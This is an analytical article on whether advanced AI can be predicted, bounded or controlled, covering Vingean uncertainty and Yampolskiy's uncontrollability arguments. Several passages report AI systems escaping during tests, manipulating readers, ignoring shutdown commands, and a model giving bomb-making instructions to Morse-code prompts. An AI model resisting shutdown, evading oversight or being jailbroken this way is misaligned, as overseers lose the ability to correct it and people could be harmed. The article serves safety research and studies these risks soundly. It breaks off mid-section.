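# Limits on predicting advanced AI and on bounding what it can do

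## What it means to predict or bound an AI system

Predicting an artificial intelligence (AI) system means correctly stating something about its behaviour in advance. Bounding it means stating limits that its behaviour will stay within, without saying exactly what it will do. Researchers disagree about how far either is possible for systems that outperform the people who build them, and about how much of each is needed for safety. They disagree partly because "predict" can mean several different things. These meanings are easiest to tell apart in the case of a chess engine, a program that plays chess.

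In 1997 IBM's chess engine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. None of its programmers could have predicted its next move. The *Vingean uncertainty* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about making AI systems do what people intend, explains why: anyone who could predict every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The programmers still knew that Deep Blue would probably win, and that it would never make an illegal move, such as moving a bishop along a row.

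### From single moves to limits

The hardest thing to predict about a system is a single action, such as its move in a particular game position. Exact prediction means predicting the system's action in every situation it might face.

The outcome of an AI system's actions can be easier to predict than the actions themselves. When Google launched a contest in which language models play games, it wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that specialised engines such as Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human, would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". Google could be right about this without predicting any particular move. Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary machine, RandomBlue. Suppose an opponent assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities.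 The opponent has the same expectations about either machine's next move, but expects to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. A surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a bad one, whereas a surprising move by Deep Blue probably means that its search found something the opponent missed. The opponent's prediction of the result therefore can't come from the move probabilities alone. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for having little confidence about a smarter agent's actions but much confidence about the result.

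One can also predict frequencies. The Elo rating system, as the Stockfish project's FAQ explains, predicts the score of a match from the difference between two players' ratings. By the usual formula, a player rated D points higher should take a share 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the points. An engine that wins 19 games, draws 79 and loses 2 has taken 58.5 points out of 100, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 60. That lead doesn't predict who will win a particular game, and it can change with the time limit, the opening positions or the pool of opponents. Any forecast of this kind can fail when people use a system in situations that differ from those in which it was trained or tested, a difference AI researchers call a distribution shift.

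The last kind of limit is one that a system never crosses. An engine like Stockfish generates its candidate moves from the rules of chess and chooses among them, so it can't choose an illegal move. This assumes that the starting position is legal. The developers wrote the program for legal positions, and it may crash on an illegal one.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn chess from text and have no filter that blocks illegal moves. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 1,500 positions, some common in master games, some reached by random legal moves, and some with pieces scattered over the board. Every model proposed illegal moves much more often as the positions became more unusual, although the rules are the same in all of them. *ChessArena*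 (2025), a tournament for language models, recorded no illegal moves by Maia, an engine modelled on human play, and a rate of 8.7 per cent for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking. Listing the legal moves in the prompt cut that rate to 0.3 per cent, which made illegal moves rare but did not rule them out.

### Capabilities, propensities and bounds

A capability is what a system can do if someone uses or prompts it well, whether or not it tends to do so. A propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be able to find the most productive assignment but still choose worse ones because it favours one gender or age group.

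The two also behave differently in the mathematics of testing. More capability never hurts, so a standard model makes the chance of success climb steadily with ability:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a the steepness of the curve. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a system that is too cautious takes the first, one that is too risk-seeking takes the last, and both earn less on average than they would from the second. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiplied two such curves, one rising at the lower edge of an ideal band and one falling at the upper edge, and rescaled the product so that it peaks at 1. They then used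 prompts to push six families of language models towards either extreme of traits such as risk aversion. Propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on separate tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted better than either alone. According to *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), the European Union's AI Code of Practice also describes propensities as a key to predicting what AI systems do.

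A lower bound on capability shows that a system can do at least a certain amount, and one success is enough to establish it. For example, a single win against a grandmaster shows that a chess program can beat one. An upper bound shows that a system can do no more than a certain amount. This is harder to establish, because a system may fail a test only because the tester asked badly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it. Testers see only performance, so they use elicitation, meaning prompting, tools and extra training, to bring out what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, mentions a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.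 Nobody discovered this until after the system's release. The agenda concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

Bounds differ in strength. A deterministic bound holds in every case that its assumptions cover, as with the engine's legal moves. A probabilistic bound gives a maximum rate and a degree of confidence, so it does not rule out a failure in any particular case. Suppose a language model plays 300 moves, in positions drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and none is illegal. A tester can then be 95 per cent confident that its rate of illegal moves is below about 1 in 100.

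An overall rate can also leave out most of what a user wants to know. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5 per cent overall. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, another's depends on fog, and two show no clear pattern. A passenger can check the weather to learn when to trust the fog-sensitive car, but has no similar way to judge the last two. The paper uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which a system will predictably work. Bounded predictability is the ability to say, with stated confidence, that behaviour, outcomes or failure rates will stay within stated limits, without foreseeing each action.

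### How a deterministic machine can be unpredictable

A digital computer running the same program from the same state with the same input does the same thing, but its behaviour may still be impossible to predict in practice. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability as the smallest forecasting error that any predictor from a chosen family can achieve within a chosen budget. If the family contains every computable function, and the system and its surroundings are deterministic, the error is zero, so a perfect predictor exists. However, finding and running that predictor may take far more resources than anyone has.

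There are three obstacles. One is that nobody knows the system's inputs in advance. Deep Blue's tenth move depended on nine moves by Kasparov, and there are roughly 10^43 legal chess positions, too many for anyone to work through beforehand.

There may also be no shortcut to running the program. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million has one, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer at once. Nobody has such a formula for Stockfish. In the forum thread *Stockfish randomicity*, syzygy (2023) points out that even a small change of settings, such as a different size of hash table, where the engine stores positions it has already examined, leads to different moves. Very simple games are an exception, since people already know the best play. The halting problem is at the other extreme, because there is a proof that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether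 it will ever stop.

Finally, a prediction can fail because the system reacts to it. For example, a program could read a forecast of "left" or "right" and go the other way. The program is simple and fully deterministic, but every forecast shown to it is wrong, while a forecast kept from it can be right.

### Language models, agents and the rerun copy

A language model is a large network of numerical weights. Its developers first adjust the weights so that the model gets better at guessing the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. They then adjust them further to favour answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Nobody writes rules that specify the resulting behaviour. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how a trained model produces text. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities,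 and a sampler draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. In the paper's toy example of a customer-service system, the options are looking up an order, escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request. Their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. An AI agent runs such a model in a loop, in which software reads the output as an action, such as a database query or a change to some code, carries it out, and feeds the result back to the model. One different token early on can change the rest of the run.

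The draw of each token is a fourth source of unpredictability, but only a weak one, because computers draw with pseudo-random numbers, which a starting value, the seed, determines completely. Two copies with the same weights, text and seed compute the same probabilities and draw the same token, so they have the same text at the next step and continue to match until the end. In principle, then, anyone can find out what a model will do by running a copy first.

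In practice, a copy of an AI system often produces different output from the original. Providers process many users' requests in one batch, the make-up of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and each addition rounds a little. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) switched off random sampling and varied only the other requests in the batch. Under ordinary batching, pairs of runs produced the same output 52.59 per cent of the time. They also traced a case in which a model running alone diverged from its own earlier run. At the 280th step, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two tokens, and the outputs differed from then on. Fixing the shape of the computation and excluding routines that vary from run to run raised agreement to 100 per cent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another remedy, from the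 company Thinking Machines Lab, which produced 1,000 identical runs but ran more slowly. The paper concludes that exact repetition is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

That conclusion seems right, but its use is limited. Running a copy shows what the system will do on one input, and someone must have that input beforehand. An agent's input includes web pages, databases, the clock and other people's replies, all of which may have changed by the time the original runs. Even a faithful rerun doesn't bound what the system might do on inputs nobody has tried.

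### Control, oversight and the dispute

How much limits on prediction matter depends on what people want predictions for. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight, which regulations tend to blur. Control means preventing failures before or during operation. A car's fuel injector works too fast for a human to supervise, so engineers build its limits in. Oversight means reviewing what a system does, often afterwards, and correcting it, as when a bank spots a fraudulent payment and reverses it. Control requires either limits that someone can state beforehand or a person who can judge quickly enough on the spot. Oversight requires someone to notice the failure, and correction is possible only if the damage can still be repaired.

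These distinctions underlie three views. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot control a system smarter than themselves because they cannot exactly predict it. Arbital agrees that people cannot exactly predict such a system's actions, but denies that this leaves them helpless, since they can still foresee the result a capable agent will bring about if they know its aim. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* asks for less than either, requiring only reliable estimates of when a system will work safely and the discipline to use it only then. The three disagree about whether control requires exact prediction, whether anyone can know a system's aims well enough to foresee its results, whether bounds drawn from tests hold in new situations and for stronger systems, and whether people can catch in time what the bounds miss.

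## The case that advanced AI cannot be predicted and so cannot be controlled

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof that nobody could predict everything such a system would do. In later work he argues that this, together with other limits on human knowledge, makes a superintelligence impossible to control. The proof holds on a strict reading of "smarter", but its conclusion is narrow, and the argument against control depends mostly on the premises that connect unpredictability to control.

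### The proof and its measure of surprise

By unpredictability Yampolskiy means that people cannot say "precisely and consistently" which steps an intelligent system will choose in pursuit of its aims, even when they know what it ultimately wants. The proof supposes that this is wrong and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions, by working out what the superintelligence would do and doing it.
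3. Someone who makes the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, however, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

This argument extends Arbital's reasoning about Deep Blue from chess to every domain. Yampolskiy makes the same point about AlphaZero, which plays Go, and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

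To measure unpredictability, Yampolskiy proposes Bayesian surprise, the difference between what an observer believes before and after seeing an action. The usual formula is

S = Σ P(h | a) log₂ [P(h | a) / P(h)]

where a is the action and the sum runs over the observer's hypotheses h. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent sure that a chess engine is preparing an attack on the left and gives 10 per cent to the right, and then one move reverses those odds. The surprise is about 2.5 bits. A move that left the odds unchanged would score zero. As a rule of thumb, Yampolskiy takes surprise to be proportional to the gap in intelligence between observer and system, but he offers no data for this. The measure also fits his definition badly. Nobody can call the toss of a coin they know to be fair, yet no toss changes their beliefs about the coin, so the surprise is zero. Bayesian surprise measures how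 much an action teaches the observer, which is different from how hard it was to foresee.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, an essay that builds on Yampolskiy's proof, argues that AI becomes harder to predict with every gain in intelligence, well before superintelligence. It considers agents that learn from rewards and use a model of their surroundings to estimate how much reward each course of action will eventually bring. A more intelligent agent has a better model, so an observer with a worse one can't reliably predict its choices. This shows that the observer will get some actions wrong, but not necessarily most of them, because many actions don't depend on the finer details of a model. For example, a patient who knows little about medicine can still predict that the surgeon will wash before operating.

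### Which decisions, and by what means

The proof rules out predicting every decision, but the most important ones may still be predictable. A club player can't foresee a grandmaster's whole game, but can usually foresee that the grandmaster will recapture after losing a queen in an exchange. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than guessing. He also thinks all sufficiently intelligent agents will share certain intermediate goals, whatever they ultimately want.

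The pessimists' own case for danger relies on predictions of this kind. Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt predict in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) that a superintelligence would foresee every way of unplugging it and find countermeasures. If the proof ruled out all useful prediction, it would rule out this one too. Predicting danger is still easier than predicting safety, because a forecast of danger needs only one kind of harmful behaviour, while a forecast of safety has to exclude every kind, including those nobody has thought of. This is a good reason for pessimism, but it is a separate argument from the proof.

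In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the proof is less than rigorous because it depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence. If "smarter" means better at every task, the conclusion nearly follows from the definition alone. If it means better at nearly every task, a person might still match the system in some area and predict it there. They add that the proof doesn't rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful, and they raise the question of how much predictability would be enough.

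The proof also leaves out tools. Someone who ran an exact copy of a superintelligence on the same inputs would know its decisions without being any smarter, just as a person with a calculator can find a square root. Yampolskiy cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's claim that nobody can predict what some complex programs will do except by running them, but running them is still a way to find out. Yampolskiy also quotes a finding by Israeli and Goldenfeld that people can predict some such processes in outline, though not in detail.

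A more serious objection is that running the copy may itself be dangerous. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy says that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but that a superintelligence might escape during the test. It could also manipulate anyone who reads its output. Predicting a superintelligence by running a copy is therefore safe only for someone who can already contain it.

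People may not need to predict an AI's decisions if it only proposes them and people can judge each proposal before acting on it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 is a correct answer takes seconds. Checking is difficult when nobody knows what to look for. In The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy contrasts a program that schedules flights, whose testers can look for specific errors such as a departure after the required arrival date, with one that invents new physics. No tester could list the ways new physics might do harm. Whether a good decision is easier to recognise than to find depends on the task, and the proof does not settle the question.

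### From unpredictability to loss of control

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, states the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case would cover the easier ones. The article with Hunt lists the tools that control would take: explaining the system's choices, predicting them, and verifying the explanations and predictions. As numbered premises, the argument from unpredictability to loss of control runs roughly as follows:

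1. No person can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. If people can't predict its decisions, they can't verify beforehand that all of them will be safe.
3. A single unsafe decision by a superintelligence could cause an irreversible catastrophe.
4. People control a system that could do this only if they have verified beforehand that it never will.
5. So people cannot control a superintelligence.

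The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Yampolskiy also puts the burden of proof on the optimists, because nobody has shown that the control problem has a solution. But he quotes a reply from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single working example would refute.

The developers of a chess engine can rule out illegal moves without predicting which legal moves it will make, so unpredictable decisions are not always unverifiable. Pessimists therefore need the narrower claim that nobody can rule out harmful behaviour in a similar way. To support this claim, they rely on theorems about undecidable questions, which no single procedure can answer correctly in every case.

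In *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum improve the argument by weakening its premise. They agree that safety doesn't require people to foresee every output, but they say it does require people to foresee whether the outcomes will fall within some target set, such as the futures in which humanity survives. They call this the prediction problem. They argue that it is more basic than the alignment problem of building AI systems whose values match people's, because nobody can know that a system is aligned without knowing what it will work towards.

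Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whether it is enough to know a system's goals depends on what a goal is. If a goal is only a summary of behaviour, as when someone says that rabbits desire carrots because they tend to eat them, then people must know the behaviour before they can know the goal. If the system learned its goal in training, people may be mistaken about what it learned. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to like red surfaces, and may paint the ground if it gets red paint. Writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no prospect of doing this with systems that learn from data. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* adds that more capable systems require more accurate estimates of their goals, since they do more damage by pursuing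 a slightly wrong goal.

This is a better argument than the proof by contradiction because it concerns outcomes rather than individual actions. But it shows only that alignment depends on prediction, not that the prediction is impossible. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is impossible because no intelligent system can predict its own deliberation with certainty. They concede that this does not rule out probabilistic predictions, and the companion essay likewise allows that good approximations of an agent's goals may be possible.

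### Whether control requires prediction

Whether control requires verification beforehand depends partly on how control is defined. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. By that definition, an unpredictable system cannot be completely controlled, but this does not rule out weaker forms of control. Brcic and Yampolskiy define control without mentioning prediction. In their definition, one system controls another if it can influence the other so as to reach desired states. A thermostat does this when it keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring and correcting the temperature, without forecasting the weather.

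Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to close this gap with the good regulator theorem, a 1970s result that they take to mean any controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. A controller for a superintelligence would then be as complex as the superintelligence and need control just as much. However, the theorem covers only the simplest optimal controllers, as Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, and a controller can be good enough without being optimal.

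*Position* (2026), a paper on AI controllability, treats control as a matter of authority and defines a system as controllable if people can still stop, constrain or override it when its usual behaviour is unsafe. People must notice the danger in time and the system must yield, but they don't need to know which unsafe action it would have taken. The paper warns that a model may follow its users' preferences in ordinary use and still ignore a stop signal. Yampolskiy and Hunt think a superintelligence would be even harder to stop, since it would exist in many copies and prepare for any attempt to switch it off. If they are right, people would lose control because the system resisted them, which could happen even if people had predicted the resistance.

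Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, extends the case to people who watch a system while it runs. He defines monitorability as the capacity to observe, understand and predict a system well enough to intervene before harm occurs, and writes it as a function M(A): I → P(U). For each input in I, the monitor must identify which of the potential advanced capabilities in U could appear, alone or together. P(U) is the set of all subsets of U, so 30 capabilities give more than a billion combinations. Yampolskiy takes this as a sign of how hard monitoring is, but the number alone doesn't show that, because a monitor can check for the 30 capabilities one at a time unless they interact. His stronger argument is that people react much more slowly than computers, so a human supervisor may notice a harmful action only after it is complete. He thinks AI monitors would also face limits, but grants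 that general trends in capability are predictable and that the development of some specific capabilities may be.

Another pessimistic argument starts from the method a thermostat uses, feedback control. A feedback system senses what is happening, models the likely result, compares it with the desired one, and corrects the difference. The argument's defenders claim that if machines that maintain and reproduce themselves spread across the world, they would have far more physical effects than any control system could sense or model, even one the machines ran themselves. Effects that happened to keep the machines going would tend to persist, and these could include temperatures and pressures that would kill people. An aligned superintelligence might foresee this and prevent it, but the defenders doubt that it could keep track of its own effects. However, control doesn't require tracking everything;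 the human body keeps its temperature steady without sensing every molecule. The argument would have to show that keeping people alive takes more control than is possible, and it includes no estimate of how much control is needed or how much is possible.

Yampolskiy also has a formal proof of uncontrollability, which relies on paradoxical orders such as "Disobey this order". A system that obeys has disobeyed, and one that disobeys has obeyed. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the proof works equally well for humans, and even for a person's control over themselves, so it reveals nothing special about AI. It also covers only explicit control, the first of four kinds that Yampolskiy illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

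- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, having judged that exercise would do them good.

Yampolskiy poses a dilemma for the other three kinds. If humans give the orders, their mistakes and malice can make the system unsafe, and if the AI decides what is best, humans are no longer in control. The dilemma shows that control and safety are different. But it rules out a workable compromise, such as a car that obeys most orders and refuses dangerous ones, only if the system must be perfectly safe.

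Haider groups the obstacles to complete control into five constraints. Incompleteness covers the paradoxical orders. Indeterminacy is the lack of an agreed moral code to give a machine. For example, there is no agreed rule for a self-driving car that must either hit pedestrians or crash into a barrier. Unverifiability comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that implies a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. An AI that acted only on what it could prove would therefore struggle to certify a more powerful successor. Incomputability refers to the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. Incorrigibility is resistance to correction. Haider cites a simulation by Carey in which an AI could ignore shutdown commands if its rewards gave it too little reason to obey.

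Only unverifiability and incomputability directly concern predicting or verifying behaviour. The operators of an incorrigible system, for example, might be able to predict exactly how it would resist them. Haider recommends accepting a small error rate and putting resources into detecting and limiting failures, and does not conclude that safety work is futile.

### Perfect safety and safer AI

The pessimists reject even a small error rate when a single error could cause an existential catastrophe. Yampolskiy and Hunt write that merely probabilistic confidence is unacceptable with stakes this high. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks podcast arguments about AI risk into premises, reconstructs Yampolskiy's reasoning as follows. Guaranteeing permanent safety would mean creating the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Nobody has ever kept complex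 software free of bugs indefinitely, and there would be no second attempt after an existential catastrophe. Yampolskiy therefore compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

The comparison with perpetual motion is misleading, because a system that happens never to fail wouldn't break the laws of physics. The chance that a system eventually fails depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 9.5 per cent over a century and to near certainty over ten thousand years. But if the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every year, the total never exceeds 0.2 per cent. Yampolskiy expects the risk to stay high because the system would keep modifying itself, meet malicious users and perhaps get hacked. Those are claims about the size of the risk, and they don't follow from the impossibility of a guarantee. When asked in The Great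 Simplification about his 99 per cent odds of human extinction, he says that the figure just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence. Even if building one is impossible, that wouldn't justify so high a number.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set a more defensible standard. They would accept probabilistic predictions that provably fall within a stated margin of error, but they know of no reliable way to make such predictions for systems likely to have general intelligence.

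Yampolskiy has never argued that safety work is pointless. In the 2019 paper, he concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but that people can still strive for "Safer AI", because they can make some predictions about the systems they design. In a later version of his controllability paper, which Berlinski quotes at length in *Is the AI control problem insoluble?*, he says that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. This is hard to reconcile with his 2020 claim that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". The two claims are consistent only if safety work reduces the risk without ever making it acceptable.

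That is roughly his position in 2026. In The Great Simplification he says that confining an AI system makes it safer and gives people more time, and he calls for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He would keep narrow tools, such as a model that only folds proteins. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also discuss restricting research, expect such a line to be hard to draw. Under some theories of intelligence, developers can separate problem-solving from motivation, so nearly all AI research is harmless, while under others any sufficiently sophisticated control process could become an agent.

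## The case that outcomes can be predicted when actions cannot

Yudkowsky and the Arbital entries accept the premise of Yampolskiy's proof, that nobody can foresee every choice of a smarter agent. But they argue that if people know what an agent is trying to do, greater skill makes its results easier to predict, even though its moves become harder to predict. An agent's goals are hard to know, however, and theorems from 2025 show how little an observer can learn about them from behaviour alone.

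### Why results can be easier to predict than moves

In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky, who calls himself a very weak chess player, lists what he could predict about a game against Kasparov. He predicts that Kasparov will win. He also predicts that Kasparov is more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn, and won't make a move that allows an immediate checkmate. Kasparov probably won't leave his queen open to capture either, although he might have a reason for sacrificing it that Yudkowsky has missed.

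In *Belief in Intelligence*, posted the next day, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than some lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky can't tell their levels apart, so in any position he would guess the same next move for both. He answers that the belief is a forecast about how the game will end, giving a higher probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. An enormous number of positions fit that description, but the forecast can still turn out false.

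As Arbital's example of RandomBlue showed, Yudkowsky can't forecast the result from his probabilities for Kasparov's moves, because he guesses each move separately and has no probabilities for whole games. Unlike a random player's moves, Kasparov's work together because he chooses each one for its effect on the result.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would predict the same if they started from another part of town. To predict this, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

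One reader of the post objected that anyone can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine. Another replied that the probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball goes, but the probabilities of Kasparov's moves aren't enough to work out who wins unless one also knows that he is trying to win. A third reader saw nothing remarkable to explain, since everyone knows what temperature a thermostat will keep even though nobody can say when it will switch the heating on. Its actions vary because it adjusts the heating to hold that temperature.

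However, the predictability of a result depends on the margin between an agent's ability and whatever stands in its way, not on ability alone. By the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent, and one rated 800 points above should score 99 per cent. Two equally strong engines should score 50 per cent each, however strong they are.

### Vinge's unknowable future

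Vinge was more pessimistic. Early in his career he proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and his editor, John Campbell, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that all forecasting meets the same obstacle once intelligences greater than our own exist, a point he called the singularity.

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on this idea, and 13 did. Several disputed the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out how strong the claim is, since if people can't know anything about the world after the singularity, they have no reason to try to steer towards a good one. He thought it was fairly safe to predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction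 of the speed of light, and that if several of them competed, economics would explain some of what they did.

Bostrom also suggested a way to predict much more. A superintelligence with advanced technology could make the world fit its values, which would come from the people who built it. Influential people at that time are likely to hold only a limited number of different values, and for each value there is a state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever it favours. The future would then follow one of a few paths, each ending in one of these states. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could give the system values its makers never intended. The forecast would then fail, and the robot that learned to like red surfaces instead of red squares shows how easily that could happen.

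The forecast about space depends less on values, because more matter and energy help with almost any aim. Arbital makes a similar point about a hypothetical alien machine. People who found superconducting cables inside it could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. One can therefore be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals, but this does little to establish whether the agent is safe.

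The physicist Michael Nielsen challenged Vinge's earlier suggestion that, after the singularity, any goal humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable. In his reply to the commentators, Vinge grants that Nielsen gave good examples of clear goals that would not be. We can predict that a system will fail at something impossible without knowing its aims, though how much physical law rules out is a separate question. Nielsen also argued that superhumans might not dominate people, just as people have never come to dominate bacteria despite being far cleverer.

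Hanson argued that any creature with a human level of understanding could understand higher levels at least in general terms, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. He kept the strong claim as an intuition and defended a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be harder to understand than past progress. He had also come to think it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition.

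In the mailing-list discussion that followed, Finney (1998) remarked that even if people are like ants to such minds, ants can predict some aspects of human behaviour. That is true, but ants may learn where people drop crumbs without ever foreseeing that someone will pave over the nest. The milder claim that people can know some things about smarter agents therefore still holds, but it remains open whether these include the things that matter most to people.

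### Coarse descriptions

Systems without goals can also be predictable in outline even when their details are not. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this for cellular automata. A simple cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that all update at once, according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. Under Wolfram's rule 146, a cell will be black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black now, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black.

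From most starting rows, this rule produces a pattern that looks random. But a run of three or more black cells can come only from a run two cells longer, and every solid run of black cells loses one cell at each end per step. A run of 101 black cells will therefore shrink to a single cell after 50 steps, whatever surrounds it, and anyone can work this out without computing the rest of the pattern.

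Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for automata in all of Wolfram's classes of behaviour. At least one of these automata can carry out any computation, so there is no general way to predict its details without running it. This weakens the inference that if nobody can predict a system without running it, nobody can predict anything about it.

The researcher can't choose which features become predictable, though. Under rule 146, the coarse description covers long runs of black cells, which soon disappear, and leaves out nearly everything else. To use this approach on an AI system, someone would have to show that the features people care about, such as whether anyone gets hurt, are among the predictable ones. One way to do that is to know the system's goal, since features become predictable when a capable agent aims for them.

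### Approving a successor

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Like Yampolskiy's proof, this rule holds only for a predictor without a machine's help.

Anyone who designs a system smarter than themselves, including an AI that rewrites its own code, must therefore decide whether to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new system will observe, what internal states it will pass through or what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers were in this position. According to Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection*, they studied how the program searched through possible games, and from this they reached a well-justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively toward that goal.

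In formal work on the problem, the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every action". A designer doesn't try to prove that the successor will do a and then b, and that both are acceptable. The designer tries to prove something of the form

for every action a: if the successor takes a, then a meets the goal.

An ordinary chess engine has a simple property of this kind, because whatever move it makes will be legal.

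Proving the same about goals is much harder. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, standard Bayesian decision theory can't express the problem because it assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. For such an agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing exactly what its future self will do. Formal logic has a different difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent. The results that avoid this cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for any outcome above a fixed threshold.

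Designers therefore know from the principle what to establish, but in most cases not how. Deep Blue is also an easier case than most, because its programmers wrote the search and the goal themselves, whereas nobody writes the goals of a system that learns from data.

### What behaviour reveals about an agent

If nobody wrote an agent's goal, people may try to infer its goal and beliefs from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much can be inferred this way. They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the decision that scores highest under that model. The model consists of variables, hidden factors with a probability distribution, and functions that compute each variable from other variables and the hidden factors. One variable is the agent's utility Y, a score between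 0 and 1. They represent a new situation by replacing some of the functions. In the simplest case, they fix a variable Z at a value z, regardless of what would normally determine it.

The main assumption is that the agent is "grounded" in its training setting, meaning that for every decision it could make there, its model gives the correct probability of everything that might follow. A grounded agent may still be wrong about why those things follow, and most of the unpredictability comes from such errors. The observer also knows the results of every decision in training, including the utility, but can't see the mechanisms that produce those results, either in the world or in the agent's model of it.

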